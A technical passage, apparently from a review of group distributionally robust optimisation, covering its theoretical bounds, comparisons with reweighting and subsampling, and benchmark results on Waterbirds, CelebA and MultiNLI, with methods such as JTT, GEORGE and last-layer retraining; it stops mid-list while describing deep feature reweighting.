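Sagawa and colleagues proved that the algorithm approaches the best possible worst-group loss if the loss is a convex function of the parameters. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, which means that it has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck. Suppose also that the loss never exceeds B_ℓ, its gradient never exceeds B_∇ in length, and the parameter vector never exceeds B_Θ. Average the parameters over all T steps. The expected gap between the worst-group loss of this average and the lowest achievable worst-group loss is then at most

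2m √( 10 (B_Θ² B_∇² + B_ℓ² log m) / T )

The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of T, the number of steps, so halving it takes four times as many steps. With four groups and all three constants equal to 1, it falls below 0.1 after about 153,000 steps.

The bound also grows with the number of groups, m. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, under this bound, getting within ε of the optimum takes on the order of m² log m / ε² examples. They attribute this to the high variance of the gradients and present methods that need on the order of m log m / ε². No method can do better than order m / ε², so in the convex case these methods are within about a factor of log m of the best possible. The saving matters more with dozens of groups than with the four in Waterbirds.

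The proof assumes that the loss is convex in the model's parameters, which is true of a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy but not of a deep network. Averaging the parameters is harmless in the convex case, but the average of two good networks can be a bad one, and Sagawa and colleagues instead evaluated the network from a single point in training. The proof also assumes independent draws from each group's distribution. A developer who reuses the same 56 waterbirds on land for hundreds of passes is sampling from those 56 images, so even in the convex case the bound would apply to the loss on those images, not on new waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues say in their conference slides that group DRO controls only the training error, which is why their networks also needed strong regularisation.

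Later theory has made slow progress on the non-convex case. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, note that existing methods for such problems guarantee only a stationary point, which need not be a good solution. They give an efficient algorithm with a stronger guarantee for a single neuron. The guarantee applies to the mixture of groups that is hardest for the best possible neuron. Under assumptions about the inputs, the learned neuron's loss on that mixture is at most a constant times the best neuron's worst-group loss, plus a small error. Modern networks have millions of neurons or more, so the case for using group DRO on them rests on experiments.

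### Group DRO and fixed reweighting

Importance weighting is a simpler way to help minority groups. The developer chooses a fixed weight w_g for each group before training and minimises the weighted sum Σ w_g L_g(θ). The usual choice gives every group the same total weight, however many examples it has. If some set of fixed weights always led to the group DRO solution, group DRO's changing weights would be a convenient way to reach that solution rather than a different method.

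For convex losses, such weights do exist. Sagawa and colleagues proved that, if the sets of allowed parameters and distributions are also convex, closed and bounded, there is a fixed mixture for which the group DRO solution has the lowest average loss. Take a model with one parameter θ and two groups with losses θ² and 4(θ − 1)²:

| Method | θ | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Worst-group loss |
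|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Weights of 2/3 and 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Group DRO | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Equal weights give too much influence to group 2, whose loss rises faster away from its minimum. Weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give exactly the group DRO solution, but the developer would need to know that solution to calculate them. In general, finding the right weights means solving an equivalent DRO problem, so reweighting saves no effort. Balancing the groups may or may not give a result close to the group DRO solution.

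For non-convex losses, there may be no right weights at all. Sagawa and colleagues show this with a dataset of two points, z₁ and z₂, and one parameter between 0 and 1. The following losses at three values of the parameter fit their example:

| Parameter | Loss on z₁ | Loss on z₂ | Worst loss | Average with weights w and 1 − w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 − w |
| θ* | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
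| θ₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | w |

Group DRO chooses θ*, where the worst loss is 0.6. With fixed weights w and 1 − w, one of the weights is at most 0.5, so either θ₁ or θ₂ has a weighted average loss of at most 0.5, compared with 0.6 for θ*. Every choice of weights therefore leads to a model that fails completely on one of the points. This could not happen if the losses were convex and θ* lay between θ₁ and θ₂, because the two losses at θ* would then add up to at most 1, and here they add up to 1.2.

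The counterexample proves that the two methods can differ, but not that they differ much in practice. Słowik and Bottou proved that, for differentiable losses, every group DRO solution is a stationary point of the average loss on some fixed mixture, even without convexity. That point may not be a minimum. In their example with two S-shaped losses, it is a local maximum, so training on the fixed mixture would move away from it. They suspect that this is rare in large networks, because training tends to visit regions where the loss is flat in most directions and curves upwards in the rest, but they say that a firm conclusion needs more evidence.

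Thudi and Maddison (2024), in *MixMax*, give another reason to expect the gap to be small for flexible models. Cross-entropy is convex in the probabilities a network outputs, though not in its parameters. They proved that if a model can represent any bounded function, and training finds the best one, then fitting a single fixed mixture of the groups solves group DRO. The right mixture is the one on which the best possible predictor has the highest loss. The one-parameter model in the counterexample is far too rigid for this result to apply. Real networks are very flexible but learn from limited data, so they fall between these two cases.

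Thudi and Maddison also used the result to develop a method for choosing the mixture. They tested it with gradient-boosted decision trees on tables of census data and CelebA annotations. Where label proportions differed moderately between groups, the method improved test accuracy by 2.3% to 5.9%, in relative terms, over balancing the groups. So a fixed mixture can be a good substitute for group DRO even where equal weights are not.

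Both approaches have little effect if a network fits every training example almost perfectly. All the group losses are then close to zero, however the groups are weighted, and as Słowik and Bottou point out, regularisation determines which of the many perfect solutions the network reaches.

### What the objective guarantees

No mixture of the groups can have a higher expected loss than the worst group, so a low worst-group loss protects the model against any change in the groups' proportions, without anyone having to predict the change. This bound is useful only if training makes the worst-group loss low. With the losses from the worked update, the bound is 1.5, which is too high to help.

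The bound on the loss also bounds the error rate. When a two-class classifier gets an example wrong, it has given the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy on that example is at least log 2, or about 0.69. A worst-group loss of 0.07 therefore means an error rate of at most about 10% on any mixture of the groups. This guarantee covers new data if L_g is the loss on the group's true distribution, but only the training examples if L_g is the loss on those examples. It also no longer holds if the data within a group change, which is why *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) adds a second uncertainty set within each group.

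When the test distribution is not a mixture of the training groups, minimising the worst-group loss can favour the wrong model. If the groups are the two training environments of the original Coloured MNIST, a model that classifies by colour has a worst-group error of 20%, and one that classifies by digit has 25%. Minimising worst-group error therefore selects the colour model, which is wrong on 90% of the test images. If the groups are instead combinations of label and colour, the colour model gets every image wrong in two of the four groups, so the same method selects the digit model.

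The test environment lies far outside the range of mixtures of the training environments. Colour matches label in 80% and 90% of examples in the two training environments but only 10% in the test environment. A weighted combination of the first two gives 10% only with weights of 8 and −7, and a mixture cannot have negative weights. *Risk extrapolation*, which *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) introduced, allows negative weights down to a chosen limit. In this example, any limit below −0.5 makes the digit the better choice, because the colour rule's error differs between the environments and extrapolation magnifies the difference. The paper's experiments confirmed the problem on trained networks, as the one with the lowest worst-case training loss, which group DRO would select, was not the one that performed best with reversed colours.

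Extrapolation assumes that future shifts will continue in the directions seen between the training groups. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that a combination with negative weights may not be a probability distribution, and that doing well on all such combinations is NP-hard, so no efficient general algorithm is known.

A model trained for mixtures can still improve on data outside them. Oren and colleagues tested their language models on hotel reviews, which were not in the training data, and found perplexity about 4 points lower than with ordinary training. Hotel reviews resemble restaurant reviews, for example in often mentioning service, so better predictions for one plausibly help with the other. However, the uncertainty set gives no bound for hotel reviews, and the objective does not measure the resemblance that the gain depended on.

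## Why large networks needed strong regularisation, 2019 to 2020

Large neural networks are usually overparameterised, meaning they have enough parameters to fit every training example, including the rare ones. Once a network fits them all, group DRO has almost no loss left to reduce, but the network can still fail on new examples from a minority group. Group DRO therefore usually helps only when something stops the network from fitting the training data perfectly.

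### Results with standard training

In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM and group DRO by fine-tuning pretrained networks, that is, training them further on each task. They used ResNet50, a standard image classifier, for Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT for MultiNLI. With standard settings, they trained for 300 epochs (passes through the data) on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. By then, every network classified at least 99% of its worst training group correctly. The test accuracies were:

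| Dataset | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |

Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO brings no improvement when networks fit the training data this closely. That holds for CelebA and MultiNLI, but Waterbirds is a partial exception, where group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 16.9 points. The standard error for this group is about two points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of test images. The group weights may affect training early on, while the losses are still large, and so lead the two methods to different networks that both fit all the training data. Even with this gain, group DRO misclassified 23% of the worst test group after fitting every training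 example.

### Strong penalties and early stopping

Regularisation is any technique that limits how closely a model fits its training data. An ℓ2 penalty, closely related to weight decay, adds λ‖θ‖² to the loss, which discourages large parameters. Sagawa and colleagues raised λ from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. In separate runs they used early stopping, ending training after one epoch on the image datasets and three on MultiNLI. The table gives worst-group accuracies:

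| Dataset and regularisation | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

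Group DRO's average test accuracy was never more than 2.8 points below ERM's under the same regularisation.

The same regularisation made ERM worse on the image tasks. When a network can't fit every training example, its errors on a small group add little to the average loss that ERM minimises, but they would dominate the group DRO objective.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, give a mathematical reason why a penalty can increase ERM's reliance on a spurious feature. They study linear regression on data where the label depends only on the core features, but the spurious features correlate with them. To measure reliance, they replace the core part of an input with an unrelated one, such as a boat on a blue background with a truck, and calculate how far the model's output still follows the original label. With enough data and no penalty,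 the expected reliance is zero. The penalty is smaller when the weight is shared among correlated features than when it is all on the core ones, so reliance at first rises with the penalty's strength, λ. Under their assumptions, the λ with the lowest in-distribution test loss lies in the range where reliance is still rising. Tuning ERM on ordinary validation data would therefore select a model that uses the spurious feature. These results are about regression, not fine-tuned image classifiers, but they are consistent with ERM's fall from 60.0% to 21.3% on Waterbirds.

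Penalties did not help on MultiNLI, where only early stopping worked. Sagawa and colleagues tried seven penalty strengths (λ) between 0.01 and 10, and BERT's worst-group accuracy stayed about the same or fell.

### Adjusting for group size

A strong penalty narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, but not equally for all groups. In the Waterbirds network trained with group DRO, the gap was still 15.4 points for the smallest group and only 1.0 for the largest. Equal training losses can therefore turn into unequal test losses. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added a term that depends on the size of the group:

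min over θ of max over g of [ L̂_g(θ) + C/√n_g ]

Here L̂_g is the average loss on the training examples of group g, n_g is the number of those examples, and C is a constant the developer chooses using validation data. The term is a rough estimate of how far the group's test loss will exceed its training loss.

C = 2 gave the best validation result on Waterbirds. With this setting, the extra term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so the loss on the smaller group must be about 0.23 lower for the two groups to count equally. With C = 4, the correction was too strong, and accuracy on the large groups fell.

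This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the smallest group has 1,387 training examples and the train-test gaps varied less between groups, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. The adjustment terms matter in group DRO because they can change which group is the worst, whereas in ERM they would add up to a constant and have no effect.

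### Upweighting and inexact groups

Sagawa and colleagues also compared group DRO with upweighting, for which they sampled every group equally often. They tuned the penalty and the stopping time for each method, selecting the model with the best worst-group validation accuracy. For group DRO they tuned C as well, though only at one penalty strength. The worst-group test accuracies were:

| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
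|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the image tasks, upweighting achieved most of the gain. Group DRO led upweighting by 3.4 points on Waterbirds, about two standard errors, and by 5.6 points on CelebA, about one and a half. The size adjustment may explain the Waterbirds lead, since group DRO without it had reached at most 86.0% in the earlier, less thoroughly tuned runs. MultiNLI gives much stronger evidence for group DRO. Upweighting did worse than ERM there, apparently because its fixed weights favoured the rare group too heavily over the others.

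All of these results depend on knowing the spurious attribute. In another CelebA experiment with a strong penalty, Sagawa and colleagues replaced "male" with a related attribute, "wearing lipstick", and added four distractors (eyeglasses, smiling, double chin and oval face). The five attributes and the hair-colour label give 2⁶ = 64 groups. The network reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. Group DRO can therefore tolerate irrelevant attributes and an imperfect substitute for the right one. The experiment is less informative about cases where none of the labelled attributes can stand in for the spurious one.

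### Why larger models can rely more on the shortcut

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues varied the size of the model. On CelebA, they trained versions of a smaller network, ResNet10, with widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed the images through a fixed pretrained network, turned its output into 1 to 10,000 random features, and fitted a linear classifier to these. They gave every group the same fixed total weight instead of using group DRO.

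With reweighting, larger models had a lower average error but a higher worst-group error. On CelebA, the smallest network got 12.4% of the worst group wrong in training and 25.6% in testing. Large networks made no training errors but got more than 60% of the worst test group wrong. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group test error was 26.6%, from a model with 90 random features, and no model that fitted all the training data did better than 42.4%. Under ERM, which does not reweight, the worst-group error was high at every size, above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds, so reweighting lost its benefit in large models.

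Sagawa and colleagues propose an explanation based on memorisation. A model memorises an example if it classifies it correctly by using incidental noise in that example, which doesn't help it classify any others. An overparameterised model can fit the training data either by using the core feature and memorising the examples where that feature is unclear, or by using the spurious feature and memorising the minority examples. Sagawa and colleagues hypothesise that training favours whichever solution needs less memorisation.

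They made this precise with a toy model. Each input contains a core feature (the label, −1 or 1, plus noise), a spurious feature (the attribute, −1 or 1, plus noise) and N features of pure noise. When N is large, the noise vectors of different examples are almost at right angles to each other, so a linear classifier can change its output on one training example while barely affecting the rest. Without a penalty, training converges in direction to the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that fit every training example with a margin of at least 1. The margin is the classifier's output multiplied by the correct label, so it is negative when the prediction is wrong.

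Each memorised example makes the weights larger. If a classifier uses a nearly noiseless spurious feature, its squared weights need only grow in proportion to the number of minority examples. If it uses a noisy core feature, they grow in proportion to the whole training set, because noise obscures a fixed share of all examples. Suppose that the core feature has the wrong sign for 16% of examples, which is the rate when its noise has a standard deviation of 1, and that the spurious feature has no noise. Counting only the examples that each feature gets wrong, the classifier has to memorise:

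| Training set | Using the core feature | Using the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| 950 majority and 50 minority examples | about 160 | 50 |
| 50 majority and 50 minority examples | about 16 | 50 |

With the larger training set, a model that relies on the spurious feature has to memorise less. Reweighting can't change this, because the max-margin classifier is the same whatever positive weights the examples have. Sagawa and colleagues proved that, with a majority share of at least 99.95% and enough noise features, the worst-group error is very likely to be at least two thirds. In a comparable setting without noise features, reweighting keeps it below a quarter. These conditions are extreme, but in simulations with a 90% majority the worst-group error also rose, from 28.5% at the best small size to about 55% in very large models. Large models did better than small ones when the groups were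 balanced or when noise replaced the spurious signal.

Discarding data can help, as the second row of the table shows. Subsampling removes random examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. On CelebA this left 3.4% of the training data, yet a large network trained on it had a worst-group error of 15.1%, against 25.6% for the small reweighted network. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%, but a large network trained by ERM on all the data had an average error of 4.6%. Later researchers developed data balancing into a rival to group DRO.

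Strong penalties also reduced the worst-group error of large reweighted models, in line with the 2019 results. Large models still did not always match smaller ones, since a small model did best on CelebA.

The toy model assumes that the core feature is noisier than the spurious one. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that this need not be true. The assumption fits Waterbirds poorly, because the bird fully determines the label in that dataset, apart from the labelling errors.

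### Failures when the core feature is enough

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, explain why ERM can rely on a spurious feature even when the core features alone predict every label. They restrict their theory to easy tasks, in which a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly using the core features, and these features have the same distribution in training and testing. The spurious feature takes two values in training and is independent of the core features within each class.

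The simplest such task has one core feature, equal to the label (−1 or 1), and a spurious feature that equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise. This gives four possible points, like the four groups in Waterbirds. The max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature as long as all four points occur, however strong the correlation. Real data must therefore differ from these four points in a way that makes classifiers use the spurious feature. Nagarajan and colleagues identify two causes, which they call geometric and statistical skew.

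Geometric skew arises because fitting more examples takes larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this on MNIST digits and on CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They suspect this happens because larger samples contain more rare, hard examples. A majority group of thousands of examples then needs larger weights on the core features than a minority group of dozens. The classifier can keep its weights small by using the spurious feature for the hard majority examples.

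Suppose that the core feature is 1 times the label for the hardest majority example but 3 times the label for the hardest minority example, and that the spurious feature is 1 times the label in the majority and −1 times the label in the minority. These numbers are invented, but they give an exact solution:

| Classifier | Core weight | Spurious weight | Margin, hardest majority example | Margin, hardest minority example | Sum of squared weights |
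|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Max-margin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Both classifiers fit the training data, and the max-margin one has smaller weights. But a new minority example as hard as the hardest majority example would have a margin of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, on the decision boundary. The max-margin classifier would get any harder minority example wrong.

In the general result, r is the size of the weights needed to fit the minority from the core features alone, divided by the size needed to fit all the data that way. If the spurious feature is −1 or 1, its weight in the max-margin classifier lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. When r is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6, so reversing the spurious feature lowers the margin by at least 1.2, and an example with a margin of 1 is then misclassified. When r is 1, the upper limit is zero and the classifier ignores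 the feature.

Statistical skew arises because gradient descent is slow. At the start of training, all examples have similar losses, so if the spurious feature matches the label in a fraction p of examples, the first updates increase its weight in proportion to 2p − 1, which is 0.9 when p is 95%. Later updates should eventually make this weight negligible relative to the core feature's weight, but they do so slowly because the gradients shrink as the loss falls. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the spurious feature's relative influence declines only as 1/ln t, where t is training time, and more slowly for stronger correlations.

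For the four points with p = 0.95 and an exponential loss (which behaves much like cross-entropy), the spurious weight levels off at ½ ln 19, or about 1.47, while the core weight grows roughly as ln t. The ratio of spurious to core weight falls to 0.2 after about 3,600 units of time and to 0.1 after about 5.7 million.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of the same images, adding a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They duplicated the first copy until it was ten times as large as the second. Duplicates add no new hard examples, so they leave the geometry unchanged. On both MNIST and CIFAR10 tasks, networks trained on the duplicated data were still less robust to changes in the spurious feature than those trained on the balanced data.

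Reweighting should help with statistical skew, because giving the minority ten times the weight would cancel the duplication. But it doesn't change the max-margin classifier, so the geometric skew remains. This is consistent with the failure of group DRO on CelebA after long training. Subsampling can reduce both skews, because it leaves the majority with no more examples than the minority, and probably no more hard ones.

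An attribute can cause failure even if it doesn't predict the label. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a ResNet to distinguish cats from dogs in tinted photographs. Most of the photographs were blue and a few were green, in the same proportions for cats and dogs. Accuracy fell by at least 20% when all the test photographs were green. A developer who looked only for attributes that correlate with the label would have had no reason to treat green photographs as a minority group.

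### Size and memorisation in pretrained networks

Later work narrowed the claim that larger models are worse for minority groups. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained several families of image networks and BERT with ERM. Larger models did no worse on the worst group in any setting. Among pretrained models, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, with no clear change on CelebA. Size made little difference to networks trained from random weights. These results don't contradict the 2020 study, which found the harm under reweighting. Pham and colleagues still recommend group DRO rather than ERM when group labels are available.

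In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that the effect of model size on worst-group accuracy depends on how the developer balances the classes. They fine-tuned pretrained image and language models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. With suitable balancing, larger models had higher worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 points even among models that fitted every training example. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, larger models did no better or did worse. Sampling the smaller class more often, or giving it more weight, made worst-group accuracy collapse during long training on CelebA and CivilComments. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the minority group within the smaller class, because the network trains on the same few examples repeatedly.

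There is also some direct evidence of memorisation. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ERM, then switched off up to three of its channels (small groups of parameters). Training accuracy changed by up to 12.0 points on the minority groups but by at most 2.2 on the majority groups. Accuracy on minority test images stayed relatively stable, as expected if the channels store particular training images. However, the network had fitted only 47.8% of the landbirds on water and 69.6% of the waterbirds on land in training, and memorisation can't explain its errors on test images like the ones it failed to fit. *FairDropout* (2025) reports similar signs of memorisation for blond men in CelebA, along with a large gap between training and test accuracy.

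Regularisation still matters for much larger pretrained models. *STaR-DRO* (2026) tests a method that gives more weight to difficult groups, as group DRO does. On a three-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3.2, raising the weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the validation loss on all nine groups and narrowed the differences between them.

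## Training without group labels and retraining the last layer, 2020 to 2026

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, which for CelebA means recording the spurious attribute of 162,770 photographs. From 2020, researchers developed methods that need few or no group labels, and some nearly matched group DRO on the standard benchmarks. Later experiments with much simpler methods suggested that most researchers had been wrong about why ordinary training fails.

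### Inferring groups from errors

*Just Train Twice* presents a method of the same name (JTT), which uses a network's early mistakes as a substitute for group labels. It has four steps:

1. Train a network with ERM for a limited number of epochs, T.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies. These form the error set.
3. Build a new training set in which each example from the error set appears λ times and every other example appears once.
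4. Train a new network on this set with ERM.

The method depends on the first network relying on the spurious attribute, because its mistakes then fall mostly on the minority groups. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate how large this effect should be. Suppose that the attribute matches the label in a share ρ of the examples, and that the network's prediction follows the attribute with probability 1 − ε. The minority groups' share of the errors is then

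(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

With ρ = 0.95, this share is 72% if ε is 0.02, but only 17% if ε is 0.2. The length of the first stage therefore matters, because a network that trains for too long also fits the minority examples, leaving few errors to collect. On Waterbirds, JTT did well when T was between 40 and 60 epochs and worse when T was shorter or longer.

The actual error set on Waterbirds was less pure than the formula suggests. These shares follow from the figures in *Just Train Twice*:

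| Group | Share of training set | Share of error set |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 19% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 27% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 53% |
| Landbirds on land | 72.9% | 1.5% |

More than half of the errors were waterbirds on water, a majority group, probably because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing these images from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so JTT was correcting for the class imbalance as well as the background. Replacing each image in the full error set with a random one from the same group left accuracy almost unchanged at 86%, which shows that the mix of groups mattered rather than the particular images.

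JTT resembles DRO with freely weighted examples, but that kind of DRO reached only 75.9% on Waterbirds. It chooses the hardest examples again at every step, whereas JTT chooses them once. JTT's accuracy fell to 77.1% when its error set was recomputed every 10 epochs and to 72.1% when it was recomputed every 20, but was 88.6% when it was recomputed every 50.

### Clusters and group probabilities

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, look for groups in the network's features, the numbers that its last layer receives as input. If two groups within a class had the same distribution of features, the last layer would treat them identically and make equally many errors on both. A large difference in accuracy therefore implies that the features separate the groups at least partly. Their method, GEORGE, uses this in four steps:

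1. Train a network with ERM and record its features for every training example.
2. Compress the features to a few dimensions.
3. Cluster the examples of each class separately, with an automatic rule for the number of clusters.
4. Train a new network with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

GEORGE uses no group labels at any stage, and it stops training based on accuracy on the worst cluster of validation examples. It reached 76.2% on Waterbirds, compared with 63.3% for ERM, and 53.7% on CelebA, compared with 40.3% for ERM.

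The CelebA clusters were poor. The cluster that best matched the blond men contained most of them, but blond men could make up as little as 14% of it. Sohoni and colleagues then clustered features from BiT, an image network pretrained on a very large dataset. Blond men now made up at least 93% of the best cluster, and group DRO with these clusters reached 87.3%, close to the 89.3% it reached with the true groups. Group DRO can therefore work with somewhat noisy group labels, but not with clusters as mixed as the original ones. On the other datasets, BiT's features gave worse results than the network's own, so a developer without group labels would have had trouble knowing which features to use.

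The clusters can also reveal groups that nobody has labelled. In a dataset used to train models to tell benign skin lesions from malignant ones, many benign images contain a brightly coloured patch. In 70% of runs, GEORGE split the benign images without a patch into two groups, one of which consisted mostly of lesions that had needed a biopsy. Models ranked these harder cases less accurately, and training on the clusters did not improve performance on these lesions.

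A developer who can label a small sample has another option. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, train a separate classifier on the sample to predict the spurious attribute, then apply it to the whole training set. Their method, PG-DRO, keeps the predicted probabilities instead of assigning each example to one group. If the classifier gives a landbird's background a 70% chance of being land, 70% of the bird's loss counts towards landbirds on land and 30% towards landbirds on water. The objective is

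min over θ of max over g of [ (1/ñ_g) Σᵢ Q_g(xᵢ) ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + C/√ñ_g ]

where Q_g(xᵢ) is the probability that example i belongs to group g, and ñ_g is the sum of these probabilities over the training set. If every probability is 0 or 1, this is group DRO with its adjustment for group size.

When Ghosal and Li trained the attribute classifier on the benchmarks' validation sets, PG-DRO reached 91.0% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA, compared with 90.7% and 88.7% for group DRO in the same study. These differences are within the variation between runs, so the two methods performed about equally. With group labels for only 5% of the validation images, about 60 on Waterbirds and 990 on CelebA, PG-DRO reached 89.2% and 89.4%. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) simplifies the procedure by training the attribute classifier and the main network together.

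### The labels in the validation set

The table compares these methods with the published results for group DRO. The methods may use the validation labels to choose hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, penalty strength and number of epochs).

| Method | Group labels, training set | Group labels, validation set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | hyperparameters | 72.6% | 47.2% |
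| GEORGE | none | none | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| JTT | none | hyperparameters | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| PG-DRO | none | hyperparameters and attribute classifier | 91.0% | 90.0% |
| Group DRO | all | hyperparameters | 91.4% | 88.9% |

Much of JTT's advantage over GEORGE may come from the validation labels. Choosing JTT's hyperparameters by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered its worst-group accuracy to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, both below the ERM figures in the table. Tuning on average accuracy tends to select weaker penalties and longer training, and reweighting loses its effect under those conditions.

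A small number of labels is often enough. JTT reached 86.9% with a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set (119 images), but fell to 76.0% with a twentieth, which would contain about seven waterbirds on land.

Even an unlabelled validation set can contain information about groups. Sohoni and colleagues first weighted the Waterbirds validation images to match the group proportions in training. When they instead left the set balanced, GEORGE's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 83.3%, close to the 83.8% it reached when they chose the stopping point with true group labels.

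### Balancing the data

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested whether such elaborate methods were necessary. They compared them with subsampling and reweighting, each of which can balance either the groups or the classes. Every method got 50 random combinations of hyperparameters, and they selected the best combination and stopping point by worst-group validation accuracy. The test results were:

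| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| JTT | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% |
| Reweighting classes | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Subsampling classes | 82.4% | 79.9% | 64.9% | 51.2% |
| Reweighting groups | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Subsampling groups | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

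Perhaps the most surprising result is that the wider search raised ERM to 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, from the 63.7% and 47.8% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported after tuning it. ERM still trained without group labels, but the search used them to pick, from many networks at many points in training, the one that did best on the rare groups. With the same search, JTT had no clear advantage over ERM except on CivilComments, where reweighting the classes worked equally well.

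Subsampling the groups leaves 224 training images on Waterbirds, 56 from each group, but it matched group DRO there. Across all the datasets except MultiNLI, it averaged 82.2%, against 81.3% for group DRO. It also depended least on regularisation. Without early stopping or strong weight decay, its average over the four datasets fell by 1.5 points, compared with 12 for reweighting groups and 10.3 for group DRO. This result agrees with the max-margin theory of overparameterised models.

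MultiNLI is an exception, where group DRO led the next best method by 8.4 points. Only about 7% of its training examples contain the negation words, so a model needs other features to classify the rest. Subsampling the groups discards about 96% of the data to remove a weak correlation. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that group DRO does better because it can adjust the weights by smaller amounts.

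They also cast doubt on the benchmarks. If 224 images are enough to match the best methods on Waterbirds, either the task is too easy or the other methods make poor use of the remaining 4,571 images. The pretrained network must already have learned most of what it needed to recognise a bird, since 224 images are too few to teach it that.

### Refitting only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, examined what a network learns when its predictions rely on the background. They trained ImageNet-pretrained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations, then tested them on the usual images and on the same birds against plain grey. Worst-group accuracies were:

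| Training backgrounds that match the bird | Usual test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row was trained without any images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, and it misclassified most test images from its worst group. On grey backgrounds, it recognised the birds about as well as the network trained on balanced backgrounds. It had therefore learned the features it needed to recognise the birds, but land and water backgrounds outweighed those features in its predictions.

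The network's output supports this explanation, because its score for a picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose a positive total means "waterbird", a waterbird adds 2, water adds 3 and land subtracts 3. A waterbird on land then scores −1, which is wrong, while the same bird on a grey background scores 2. Halving the weight on the background raises the score on land to 0.5, which corrects the error without the network having to learn anything new about birds.

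Deep feature reweighting (DFR) makes this kind of correction:

1. Train a network with ERM on the ordinary training set.
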